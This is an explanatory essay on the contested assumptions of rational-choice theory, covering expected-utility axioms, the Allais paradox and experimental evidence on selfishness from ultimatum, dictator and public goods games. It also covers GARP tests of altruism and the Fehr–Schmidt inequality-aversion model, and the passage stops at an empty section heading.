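# Why rational-choice theory's assumptions about self-interest, commensurable value and probability are contested

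## What does the classical rational-choice model assume?

Rational-choice theory is a family of models in which people choose the option they rank highest, given their beliefs about the consequences of each. Economists developed it mainly to study markets, and have since applied it to subjects such as crime, marriage and racial discrimination. Political scientists and sociologists have also adopted it. Philosophers study its core under the name of decision theory, usually as an account of how people ought to choose. The classical version rests on expected utility, a way of scoring options with uncertain outcomes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a short list of axioms in 1944.

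Critics have disputed almost every part of the classical rational-choice model. Three disputes have lasted especially long: whether people pursue only their own gain, whether everything they value can be measured on a single scale, and whether the possible results of a choice have definite probabilities. Defenders often reply, sometimes correctly, that the model never included the assumption under attack, so it helps to know what it does assume.

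One small decision is enough to show it. A nurse has a secure post in a hospital near home and an offer from a hospital abroad. The post abroad may turn out splendidly or it may fail, and she puts the probability of success at 0.7. On a scale that runs from 0 for failure abroad to 1 for success there, the post at home gets 0.6. To rank the two posts, multiply each score by its probability and add up:

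- post abroad: (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7
- post at home: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

On these numbers, she should go. The calculation raises all three disputes. The scores might measure only her own gain, or they might also count the effects on her patients and the parents she would leave behind. The calculation reduces each outcome, including its pay, friendships and duties, to a single number. It also needs some source for the 0.7 probability.

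### Preference and the four axioms

The modern theory starts with preferences and derives utility scores from them. A person prefers one option to another when she ranks it higher, all things considered. A ≽ B means that she ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she prefers A (A ≻ B). If both hold, she is indifferent (A ~ B). Options can be plain outcomes or lotteries over outcomes, and {pA, (1 − p)C} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

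Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory puts four conditions on this ranking:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which B ~ {pA, (1 − p)C}. Some lottery over the better and the worse option exactly matches the one in between.
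- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when {pA, (1 − p)C} ≽ {pB, (1 − p)C}. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

Transitivity has the simplest defence. Suppose someone ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, but prefers A to C. A trader could give her B for A, then C for B, then charge her a dollar to trade C back for A, and repeat the cycle, taking a dollar each time.

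Continuity is harder to accept when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. Many people feel that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, to gain ten dollars. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would presumably cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a minute chance of being killed by a car.

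The independence axiom has been criticized the most. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In the encyclopedia's version, there are a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. If tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. The change affects both options equally, so under independence it should not alter anyone's choice. People who see this often keep both preferences anyway, because they think a small risk of getting nothing matters more when the alternative is certain.

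### From a ranking to a number

A utility function u assigns one number to each outcome in a way that reproduces the person's ranking. If a lottery L yields outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as great as the second's. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

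The nurse's case shows roughly how the proof works. Success abroad is the best outcome and failure there is the worst. By continuity, she ranks some lottery between those two equal to the post at home. To find it, we offer to swap the post at home for a 50 per cent chance of success abroad and a 50 per cent chance of failure. If she refuses, we raise the chance of success until she is indifferent. The 0.6 means only that she becomes indifferent at 60 per cent.

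Suppose a recruiting agency offers to toss a coin for her, with heads giving her the post abroad and tails the post at home. By independence, she can replace the post at home in the coin toss with the lottery that matches it, and her ranking will not change. The only possible outcomes are then success and failure abroad, and the probability of success is (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.65. This step also requires her to treat a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery it reduces to. Any option can be reduced in the same way to a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Independence also implies that she prefers whichever of these lotteries gives the best outcome a higher probability, so ranking options by that probability is the same as ranking them by expected utility.

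The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If failure abroad is set at 20 and success at 70, the post at home moves to 50 and the post abroad to 55, so the verdict is the same. The relative spacing of the outcomes does matter. If only the value of the post at home rises, from 0.6 to 0.8, the three outcomes keep their order, but staying becomes the better choice because 0.8 exceeds 0.7. The scale also applies only to her. A colleague could give identical answers throughout and consider success abroad only the least bad outcome, while she would be overjoyed by it. The theorem does not justify comparing their utilities.

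The theorem shows that someone with orderly preferences chooses as if she did sums in her head. It does not show that the nurse actually does them. Utility here summarizes her preferences, so it cannot also be what produced them. Much confusion about the model comes from treating utility as a substance she is trying to get more of.

### Whose good the numbers measure

Earlier economists did treat utility as a substance. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth treated it as a quantity of pleasure and sketched a science of "Man as a pleasure machine", modeled on physics, in which pleasure tends to a maximum as energy does. The book also contains the best-known statement of the selfish model, in which Edgeworth says that economics starts from the rule that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest."

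Edgeworth's principle is more modest in context than it sounds. He divided the calculus of pleasure into economics, where each agent seeks the most for himself, and utilitarian ethics, where everyone seeks the greatest total. Baccini (2025) reads his early work, up to and including this book, as an attempt to turn utilitarianism into an exact science, which makes the egoist of the economic half look like one part of a larger project. On the same page as the principle, Edgeworth allows that a real person may fall between the two extremes and give other people's happiness a fraction of the weight he gives his own. In a footnote he calls the definitions that follow good enough for "tentative studies". Later economists were less careful, and Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), quoted the principle and observed that this view of human beings had persisted in economic models.

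Modern defenders of the model reject the assumption of self-interest. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Gary Becker (1992) argued that the economic approach is a method of analysis that assumes nothing about motives. People maximise welfare as they themselves conceive it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic." Becker's work on discrimination depended on this, because it allowed for employees who refuse to work under a woman even when the pay is good and customers who avoid a black car salesman, though neither preference makes them richer. The model also allows for admirable preferences, such as that of a parent who would rather die than let a child die, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

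The classical model therefore has two versions. The thin version consists of the consistency rules on preferences and leaves open what people want. The thick version adds the assumption of self-interest, that people rank options by their own gain. Nuno Martins reports that Sen drew much the same distinction between an "internal consistency" approach and a "self-interest pursuit" approach.

The axioms above belong to the thin version, since none of them concerns whose good is at stake. The nurse may want the post abroad for the salary, or because the hospital there has nobody else to run its children's ward. The sum comes out the same as long as she would still trade the post at home for a 60 per cent chance of success. The social theorist Jon Elster argues, in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), that rationality and self-interest are independent. A rational person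 can be an altruist, and a person can be both selfish and irrational if he concludes that he ought to do the generous thing but, from weakness of will, does what suits him. Elster keeps self-interest as the natural starting point for research because it is the simplest hypothesis about motives, but evidence can refute it.

The thin version lets any emotion or value count as a preference, so acting on any of them is rational as long as the person is consistent. The model alone therefore gives little idea of what she will do next. Predicting behavior requires a further assumption about what people want, and economists have most often assumed self-interest.

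### Why each outcome gets one number

The single scale, by contrast, does come from the axioms. Completeness ensures that the nurse can rank the post at home against every lottery on the post abroad, from certain failure to certain success. Continuity ensures that the nurse values one of those lotteries exactly as much as the post at home. The chance of success in that lottery is the number that represents the value of the post at home. Transitivity and independence keep such numbers in order and make it legitimate to average them.

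The nurse's preferences yield a single number only if they satisfy both completeness and continuity. Suppose she neither prefers a 60 per cent chance of success abroad to the post at home, nor prefers the post at home, nor considers them equal, and the same is true at 55 and 65 per cent. Completeness then fails, and there is no single probability at which she is indifferent. Or suppose that failure abroad would mean breaking a promise to support her father, and she will not risk that for her career. She still prefers certain success abroad to the post at home, but she ranks any lottery with the least chance of failure below it. Continuity then fails, because no chance of success makes her indifferent. Elster suggests representing people with an overriding value of this sort by lexicographic preferences, which, like the order of words in a dictionary, compare options on the overriding value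 first and consider anything else only to break a tie.

The model assumes that a person can always rank bundles of pay and friendship, and that no difference between bundles is so great that a small enough chance cannot offset it. It does not assume that pay and friendship are the same kind of thing, or that money can buy friendship. These assumptions are weaker than the "common currency" that critics sometimes attack, but they are still demanding. The encyclopedia's article on decision theory questions whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

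How strong an assumption completeness is also depends on what a preference is. Many economists have worked with revealed preference, the view that a preference is just a pattern of choices. On that view completeness is trivial, because the nurse will either sign the contract or not, and whatever she does counts as what she preferred, even if she chose arbitrarily. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that helps to explain the choice. Completeness is then a substantial claim about her state of mind, since she might well have made no such judgement.

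### Where the 0.7 comes from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences over lotteries whose probabilities are given, as on a fair roulette wheel. Economists call situations with known probabilities risk.

Unlike someone betting on a roulette wheel, the nurse doesn't know the odds. She may have the agency's records, in which seven out of ten recruits were still in the job after a year, but she has to judge how well they apply to this hospital, this year and herself. The encyclopedia's example is a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still decide what they imply for the summit today.

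The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by deriving the probabilities from preferences. His theory starts with a person's preferences among acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If those preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents the person as maximising expected utility. The 0.7 is then a subjective probability, meaning the nurse's own degree of belief, which an observer could in principle recover from the bets she prefers. Anyone who doubts that she has such a number must therefore dispute an axiom about preference, as must anyone who doubts the single scale. One of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, rests on the same idea as independence, so people who choose as Allais described violate it too.

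Neither theory requires the belief to be sensible. Elster remarks that, on the bare model, it is rational for a man to stick a pin in a doll if he wants his enemy dead and believes the pin will kill him. Elster's fuller account therefore requires that beliefs rest on the available information, and that the person has gathered a reasonable amount of it, enough that she is not guessing but not so much that she misses the chance to act.

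### Predicting, explaining, advising

People use the rational-choice model to advise, explain and predict, and Becker did all three. Late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University, he used it to decide where to park, comparing the price of a parking lot with the likelihood and size of a fine, and left the car on the street. Walking the last few blocks, he used it to explain the city's behavior, reasoning that the city had probably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect and how much to charge. He went on to build a theory of crime that predicts, among other things, that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher sentence.

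Prediction is the least demanding of these. A health ministry estimating how many nurses will leave if foreign hospitals improve their terms needs an accurate forecast, and some economists have argued that false assumptions do no harm if the forecast is accurate.

Explaining a choice takes more than predicting it, because the beliefs and desires in the model must be the ones that caused the choice. Elster cites research finding that smokers and non-smokers both exaggerate the dangers of smoking, but that smokers also play down the danger in a self-serving way. The two errors partly cancel, so smokers' beliefs end up closer to the truth than those of non-smokers. A model that credited smokers with careful reasoning would predict what they do fairly well but explain it wrongly. Revealed preference makes explanation harder still. If the nurse's preference is nothing more than her choosing to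 go, it cannot be the reason she went.

Using the model to give advice is different from using it to predict or explain choices. People's choices often depart from expected utility. The encyclopedia's article on expected utility accepts this but denies that it settles how people should choose, just as common errors in arithmetic don't show that arithmetic is wrong. Experiments in which people give money away or avoid unknown odds therefore count first of all against the model as prediction and explanation. To challenge the model as advice, a critic has to argue that the nurse could refuse to rank the two posts, or decline to put a number on her chances abroad, without making a mistake.

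## Do people act only for their own gain?

Self-interest is the easiest of the three assumptions to test, at least if gain means money. An experimenter can pair anonymous strangers, give them real cash, let them decide once, and count what they give up. Someone who wants only money for herself should give up nothing. Economists have run experiments like this since the early 1980s, mostly with three simple games, and in all three many people give up money they could have had. Much of the debate since then has been over whether the experiments make people look less selfish than they are.

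### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game has two players and a sum of money, say $10. The proposer offers part of it to the responder, who knows the total. If she accepts, both keep their parts, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. The game ends after her decision.

The prediction for selfish players comes from reasoning backwards from the responder's decision. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, because rejecting it leaves her with nothing. A proposer who also cares only about money, and who expects her to think this way, should offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

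Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, with 21 pairs of players and either four or ten German marks to split. Falk gives the results in a set of lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The average offer was 37 per cent, a third of the proposers offered exactly half, and every offer was above one mark. A week later, with some experience, the proposers offered 32 per cent on average and only two offered half. The responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

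The rejections are harder to explain by selfishness than the offers are. Suppose a proposer believes that an offer of $4 is safe and that an offer of $1 has an even chance of being accepted. The $4 offer leaves him $6 and the $1 offer leaves him $4.50 on average, so even a purely selfish proposer would offer $4. But a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to stop a stranger she will never deal with again from getting $8. Researchers have since repeated the game many times. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, Fehr and Charness (2023) report that responders end up with roughly 40 per cent of the money on average.

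### The dictator game

The dictator game takes away the responder's veto. One player divides the money and the other gets whatever he leaves. A selfish dictator keeps everything, and fear of rejection cannot explain a gift.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 129 papers covering more than 41,000 games. Dictators gave away 28 per cent on average, but few gave close to that amount. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half, and 5 per cent gave everything. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and confirmed the results, except that dictators gave less if the rules also let them take money from the other player. Fehr and Charness put the typical gift lower, at around 20 per cent. Both figures are well below the usual ultimatum offer, so some of the generosity in the ultimatum game is probably caution about having an offer rejected.

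More than a third of dictators, then, do exactly what the selfish model predicts, but they aren't necessarily all selfish. In some experiments, dictators keep more when they first earn the money or win the role in a quiz. They also respect what the other player has earned. When James Konow had both players produce the money together by preparing letters, the dictators moved the split toward each person's share of the work. A dictator who keeps everything may think he deserves it, and Fehr and Charness complain that researchers too often classify such people as selfish.

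### The public goods game

In the public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and privately decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half, or sometimes doubles it, and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing.

Four players each have $10 and can contribute any of it to a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, $40 becomes $60 and each player ends up with $15. But a contributor gets back only a quarter of the $1.50 that each of her dollars becomes, so she loses 62.5 cents per dollar whatever the others do. If she keeps her $10 while the other three contribute everything, she ends up with $21.25 and they end up with $11.25 each. Selfish players should therefore all contribute nothing, which leaves each with $10 instead of $15.

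Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, report that university students usually contribute an average of 40 to 60 per cent. Here too the average is misleading, because the most common contribution is nothing and the next most common is everything.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s nearly all the players in such games were students, and students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played in much the same way. Then the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered far less than students did, and responders hardly ever rejected the offers. To find out whether this was a fluke, twelve field researchers took the games to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in Africa, Asia, South America and New Guinea. The players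 were anonymous to each other, and the stakes were at least about a day's wage.

Henrich and colleagues found that average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25 per cent, among the Quichua of Ecuador, to 57 per cent, among the Lamalera of Indonesia. Students usually offer 42 to 48 per cent. The Machiguenga offered 26 per cent on average, and their responders rejected only one offer. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 43 per cent of offers of 20 per cent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half about as often as they rejected low ones. The lowest and highest averages come from only 15 Quichua proposers and 19 Lamalera, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the spread is too wide, and appears in too many places, to be explained by small samples.

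The selfish model correctly predicts what responders did in about half of the societies in these data. Proposers came close to maximising their income in two groups, the Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania, but they did so by making offers large enough to avoid rejection. They needed to make such offers only because their responders were willing to lose money by rejecting a bad one. The model did not fit the behaviour of both proposers and responders in any society.

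Risk aversion probably doesn't explain the high offers. Expected utility theory does allow a risk-averse proposer to offer a lot even where rejection is unlikely, but Henrich and colleagues calculated how risk-averse the proposers would have to be, and the results are implausible. Even in the least extreme case, the Shona of Zimbabwe, a person would have to be indifferent between four cents for certain and an even chance of keeping nine dollars out of ten. When the researchers offered gambles to the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu, both groups liked risk.

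In three societies the researchers also ran the dictator game. The Orma, the Hadza and the Tsimane gave away 31, 20 and 32 per cent of the stake, between 60 and 86 per cent of what the same groups offered when the responder could veto the offer. Almost everyone gave something.

Age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not predict a person's offer once the researchers had controlled for that person's society. Offers were higher in societies that bought and sold more in markets, and in societies whose members gained more from working together.

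### One decision in 125 countries

The largest test so far is *Homo cooperans*, which the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published in *Science* in June 2026. They asked people to make a single decision at the end of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, which was conducted by telephone or face to face with samples meant to represent each country's population. The 101,123 participants came from 125 countries that hold 92 per cent of the world's adults. An earlier paper, *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), described the design and analysed a random half of the sample.

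In the American version, each participant chose to receive either $100 or $70. A stranger from the same country faced the same choice. If both chose $70, the researchers would give $400 to a charity that fights global warming. If only one did, there would be no donation and that person would receive $30 less than the other. In other countries, the researchers adjusted the sums for local purchasing power.

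Someone who cares only about money would prefer $100 to $70 whatever the stranger does. The donation would not noticeably benefit her either, because at the charity's prices $400 would offset about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly less than an average American causes in a year, and the benefit would be spread over the whole planet.

Worldwide, 69 per cent chose the $70. They were a majority in 121 of the 125 countries and more than three quarters in half of the countries. The rates ran from 28 per cent in Egypt to 91 or 92 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. By region, they were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa (56 per cent) and highest in Australia and New Zealand (86 per cent). Since a donation takes two cooperators, two random Egyptians would trigger one about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for two random people from the most cooperative countries.

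The interviewers also asked participants how many out of 100 people in their country would choose the $70, and the average guess was 47. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that participants underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86.0 per cent cooperated, but the average guess was 47.6.

These guesses matter because the donation depends on the other person. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 0.47 chance that the stranger will take the $70. Giving up $30 then adds an expected 0.47 × $400 = $188 to the donation, which is worth it if she values a dollar for the climate at 16 cents or more of her own money. If she puts the chance at 0.1, the expected donation is only $40, and she would have to value that dollar at 75 cents or more. So some of the 31 per cent who took the $100 may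 care a good deal about the climate but doubt that the stranger will take the $70. At the average guess, cooperating cost little relative to the expected donation. In the dictator game, a player has to give up a whole dollar for each dollar the other player receives, so the 69 per cent who took the $70 does not measure how many people would make that kind of sacrifice.

The researchers also tested whether beliefs change behavior by telling half of the sample, before they decided, that most people in the world consider climate change a serious problem (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, *Replication instructions*, 2026). This raised both their estimate of others' cooperation and their own cooperation, though only modestly, according to *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good is high* (2026), published by SAFE, the institute where Andre works.

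The differences between countries are about four times larger than chance would produce. People in richer countries cooperate more (the correlation with the logarithm of income per head is 0.62), and people in countries with a history of tight kinship networks cooperate less, though Andre and colleagues do not claim to know what causes what. However, Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues pooled more than 1,500 cooperation studies in 2022 and found no significant differences between societies, and their country scores are unrelated to those from the World Poll. Andre and colleagues answer that the older studies mixed many designs and relied mostly on students, while their own asked everyone the same question. This reply seems fair, especially since their scores correlate with those from a 42-country experiment that also used a single design.

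### How many people are selfish?

None of these games sorts people into types very well, because each asks for only one decision at one price. Experiments that ask each person to choose many times give better estimates. In a test by the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer, the player repeatedly chooses between an equal split and various unequal ones. An unequal split may favor her or the other person, and may leave her slightly richer or poorer than the equal one. Her choices show whether she will pay anything to raise or lower the other person's payoff, which a selfish player will not do.

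Some people will give up money to help others if it costs them little. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin offered students a choice between 400 each and an allocation of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person. Half chose the second, giving up $1 for every $14 the other person gained. An ordinary dictator game, where giving $1 costs $1, would not have detected a preference that weak.

In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. The table gives the percentage ranges they collected from individual samples.

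| Samples | Selfish | Altruistic | Averse to inequality | Envious or spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Kerschbamer's test | 29–58 | 28–50 | 7–12 | 2–10 |
| General population, Kerschbamer's test | 5–20 | 12–47 | 23–68 | 8–14 |
| General population, statistical clustering | 15–33 | 30–34 | 37–51 | no separate group |

The last row comes from studies in Denmark and Switzerland in which an algorithm grouped people by their choices, without a preset number of types. It puts more people in the selfish group, partly because that group includes some who are only mostly selfish. Probably between a twentieth and a third of adults are selfish, depending on the method.

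Students are the exception, with a selfish majority of 58 per cent in two of the five student samples. The people not classed as selfish are not all kind. An inequality-averse player gives when she is ahead but will pay to make a richer player poorer, and a spiteful player will pay to make others poorer even when she is already ahead. All they have in common is that they care about more than their own payoff.

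### Objections to the experiments

One objection is that people are generous in experiments because the sums are trivial, but people are also generous when the stakes are high. In the fifteen societies the pot was worth at least a day's wage, and among the Kazakhs and Torguuds of Mongolia it was worth about eight days' wages. Fehr and Charness cite experiments with stakes of up to $10,000 in which people still gave money away or rejected unfair offers. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed 37 ultimatum studies in 2004 and found that proposers offer a somewhat smaller percentage as the pot grows. But a smaller percentage of a large pot is still a lot of money, and the selfish model predicts an offer close to zero whatever the size of the pot.

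The objection has more force against the global experiment than it would if every participant had been paid. The researchers picked one country out of 114 by lot, Togo, and paid one participant in ten there. In eleven other countries, payment was illegal or impractical and the question was hypothetical. Each participant in the 114 countries therefore had about one chance in 1,140 that her decision would count, and the expected cost of choosing $70 was under three cents. According to the independence axiom, she should still choose as if the money were certain, because nothing happens the rest of the time whichever option she picks. But the satisfaction of giving an interviewer the decent answer doesn't depend on the lottery. She gets it for sure, at about a thousandth of the price. For this reason the laboratory games are better evidence on how much people will sacrifice, and the global experiment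 is better evidence on how widely cooperation varies.

The players don't know each other, but the experimenter usually knows what each of them did, so some may give because they are being watched. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues hid the dictators' choices from the experimenter as well, and giving fell by about half. Later work has weakened this result. Fehr and Charness cite a study suggesting that Hoffman's elaborate procedure made dictators doubt that a real person would receive the money, which would give them a reason to keep it. Other experiments with double anonymity found only small, insignificant effects in the dictator and ultimatum games. But *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans* (2017) describes an experiment in which telling people that their groupmates would learn how they behaved tripled their initial cooperation. Much everyday cooperation may therefore be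 meant to influence what others do next. Researchers use one-shot games to remove that incentive, and people still give in them.

Nobody has run the World Poll without an interviewer, so respondents may be answering partly to look good. Andre and colleagues show that countries with more cooperators also have higher rates of blood donation and vaccination, so the answers are related to behavior outside the poll. But people may also like others to see them giving blood.

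Participants may also seem generous because they misunderstand the game. This is a serious worry in the public goods game, where the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. But the dictator game is hard to misunderstand. In the global experiment, the researchers dropped a more complicated public goods game after people in some of the six test countries had trouble with it, and used a choice between two options instead. If some participants still didn't understand and answered at random, they would have pulled the cooperation rate toward 50 per cent. The 69 per cent rate would then understate how many of the others cooperated.

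A subtler version of the objection is that players understand the rules but only gradually learn what is in their interest. The first ultimatum players lowered their offers after a week. In public goods games with several rounds, cooperation is often extremely low by the last one. When several responders compete to accept the same offer, they settle for very little. These results look like people learning to be selfish, but Fehr and Charness offer another explanation. A responder who hates a lopsided split can't prevent it if she expects her rival to accept, so she may as well take the money herself. On this view, the presence of some selfish players, or the expectation of them, is enough to make the rest behave selfishly. The five rejections in the ultimatum players' second week fit this explanation better, since players who were learning to maximise their income should have stopped turning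 money down.

Others suspect that players bring their habits with them. In ordinary life we meet the same people again and a reputation for fairness helps us, so someone might share with an anonymous stranger out of habit, much as she says "thank you" to a machine. Henrich and colleagues did find that people's choices in the games often resembled their everyday dealings. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift creates an obligation, which would explain why responders turned down offers of more than half the money. But habits formed among familiar people should be strongest where people deal with few strangers, and the Machiguenga, who live in small and largely independent family groups, made some of the lowest offers. Offers also rose with exposure to markets. And players in the 2017 experiment cooperated far more when they learned that others would see the result, whereas people acting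 on blind habit would not have adjusted so quickly. Even if the habit account is right, the selfish prediction still fails, since people would be giving up money that they could have kept.

Last, volunteers may be nicer than average. Most laboratory players are students who signed up, although the table above shows that selfish people are far more common among students than in the general population. The World Poll picks its respondents at random, but it had to ask them whether they would take part in a decision about real money, and 81 per cent agreed. If all of the remaining 19 per cent would have taken the $100, cooperation would drop from 69 to about 56 per cent, which is still more than half. This calculation leaves out people who refused the poll altogether. Gallup corrects for them by age, sex, education and region, which helps only if people who refuse are otherwise like those who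 answer.

### Money and motives

The objections lower the figures, more in the global experiment than in the laboratory, but leave them far above zero. The thick version of the model is wrong as a general prediction of what people do with money.

That result is narrower than it may appear, because the experimenter can see only the money a player gives up. Fehr and Charness note that these experiments are not, strictly speaking, games, since a game by definition includes the players' preferences and the experimenter knows only the payments. A responder who rejects $2 might be angry, or she might be following a rule she would defend calmly. A dictator who gives away $3 might care about the stranger or might want to think well of himself. Edgeworth's egoist sought pleasure, and the data do not rule out that players take pleasure in these choices.

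The global experiment has the same gap, because people's choices don't show their motives. People who expected their compatriots to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. One person who chose the $70 may have felt that she ought to do her part if others were doing theirs, while another may have chosen it only because she thought her $30 was more likely to trigger the donation.

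## Can concern for others be written into the utility function?

A player who gives money away contradicts the thick version of the model but not necessarily the thin one, because she can rank "I get $7 and he gets $3" like any other outcome. If a dictator prefers it to "I get $10 and he gets nothing", an economist can give it the higher utility and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Her utility then depends on both players' payoffs.

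Concern for others can be written into the utility function only if that concern is consistent. No utility function can represent the preferences of someone who gives money away at random, whatever variables economists include in it.

### Do givers choose consistently?

Economists test whether a shopper's choices are consistent by changing prices and watching what she buys. Suppose she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, and later buys the second when she could have afforded the first with money to spare. No single ranking of the baskets fits both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of purchases.

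Giving also has a price, which is the amount a person loses for each dollar the other person receives. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied this price by giving 176 economics students a series of dictator games played with tokens. In one problem, each token was worth three points to the student if she kept it and one point to a stranger if she passed it on, and in another the values were reversed. A point was worth ten cents. Each student solved eight problems, or eleven in the last session, and the experimenters paid out one chosen at random.

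A student can easily break the axiom in this experiment. Suppose she has 40 tokens to divide with a stranger. When each token is worth three points to her and one to the stranger, she passes 35, which leaves her with 15 points and the stranger with 35. When the values are reversed, she passes only 5, so she gets 35 points and the stranger gets 15. In each problem she could have produced the division she chose in the other and had 13 tokens left over.

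Few students violated the axioms. Eighteen did so at least once, but for fourteen of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three students' violations as serious. The test was demanding: among simulated students who chose at random, 78 per cent violated the axioms in the eight-problem version and 95 per cent in the eleven-problem version.

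The students were consistent in different ways. Forty kept everything in every problem. Another 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 gave each token to the person for whom it was worth more. The rest came close to one of these patterns.

Andreoni and Miller also looked for spite. In the last session, 34 students faced fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the stranger, and chose how much each token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. Eight chose less than ten cents at least once, usually when the stranger would get more, and so gave up money to make the stranger poorer. Four of the eight made a set of choices that no well-behaved utility function fits.

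Most people, then, give as consistently as they shop, at least among economics students dividing money with strangers in one fixed setting. This is a success for the thin version of rational-choice theory, which assumes that preferences are consistent but not that they are selfish.

### Envy and guilt

GARP can establish that some utility function fits a person's choices, but predicting what she will do in a different game requires a specific function. Simple altruism, which always values the other player's payoff, can't explain why people reject offers in the ultimatum game, because rejecting an offer makes both players poorer.

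The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are the ones behind. For two players, where x is the person's own payoff and y is the other's, her utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

At most one of the last two terms is above zero at a time. If she is behind, she loses α for each dollar of the gap, and if she is ahead, she loses β for each dollar. So α measures envy and β measures guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A person with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away to shrink her lead, which seems very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer player $1.25 poorer.

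Take an ultimatum game over $10 and a responder with an α of 1. Rejecting gives both players nothing, so her utility is 0. Accepting gives her:

- for an offer of $4: 4 − 1 × (6 − 4) = 2, so she accepts
- for an offer of $3: 3 − 1 × (7 − 3) = −1, so she rejects

Her cut-off is $3.33, a third of the money. In general the cut-off is α/(1 + 2α) of the total, or $2.50 for an α of 0.5 and $4.44 for an α of 4. It never reaches half, so everyone accepts an equal split. A proposer who cares only about money but knows the responder's α will offer the cut-off.

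The formula also implies that nobody rejects an offer of more than half the money, because with β below 1, guilt about being ahead can't outweigh the money gained. This doesn't fit the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who turned down generous offers about as often as stingy ones.

For a dictator with $10, each dollar she gives away costs her a dollar and narrows her lead by two, which is worth 2β to her. If β is above 0.5, each dollar is worth giving until the split is equal. Giving more would cost her money and put her behind, so she stops at $5. If β is below 0.5, giving is not worth it and she keeps all $10.

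Dictators in these experiments often give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues in which about 60 per cent gave more than nothing but less than half. They suggest letting each extra dollar of a lead hurt more as the lead grows. The dictator then gives until the remaining gap bothers her too little for her to give more. But this means estimating a curve for each person instead of a single number.

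### Why fair-minded people outbid each other

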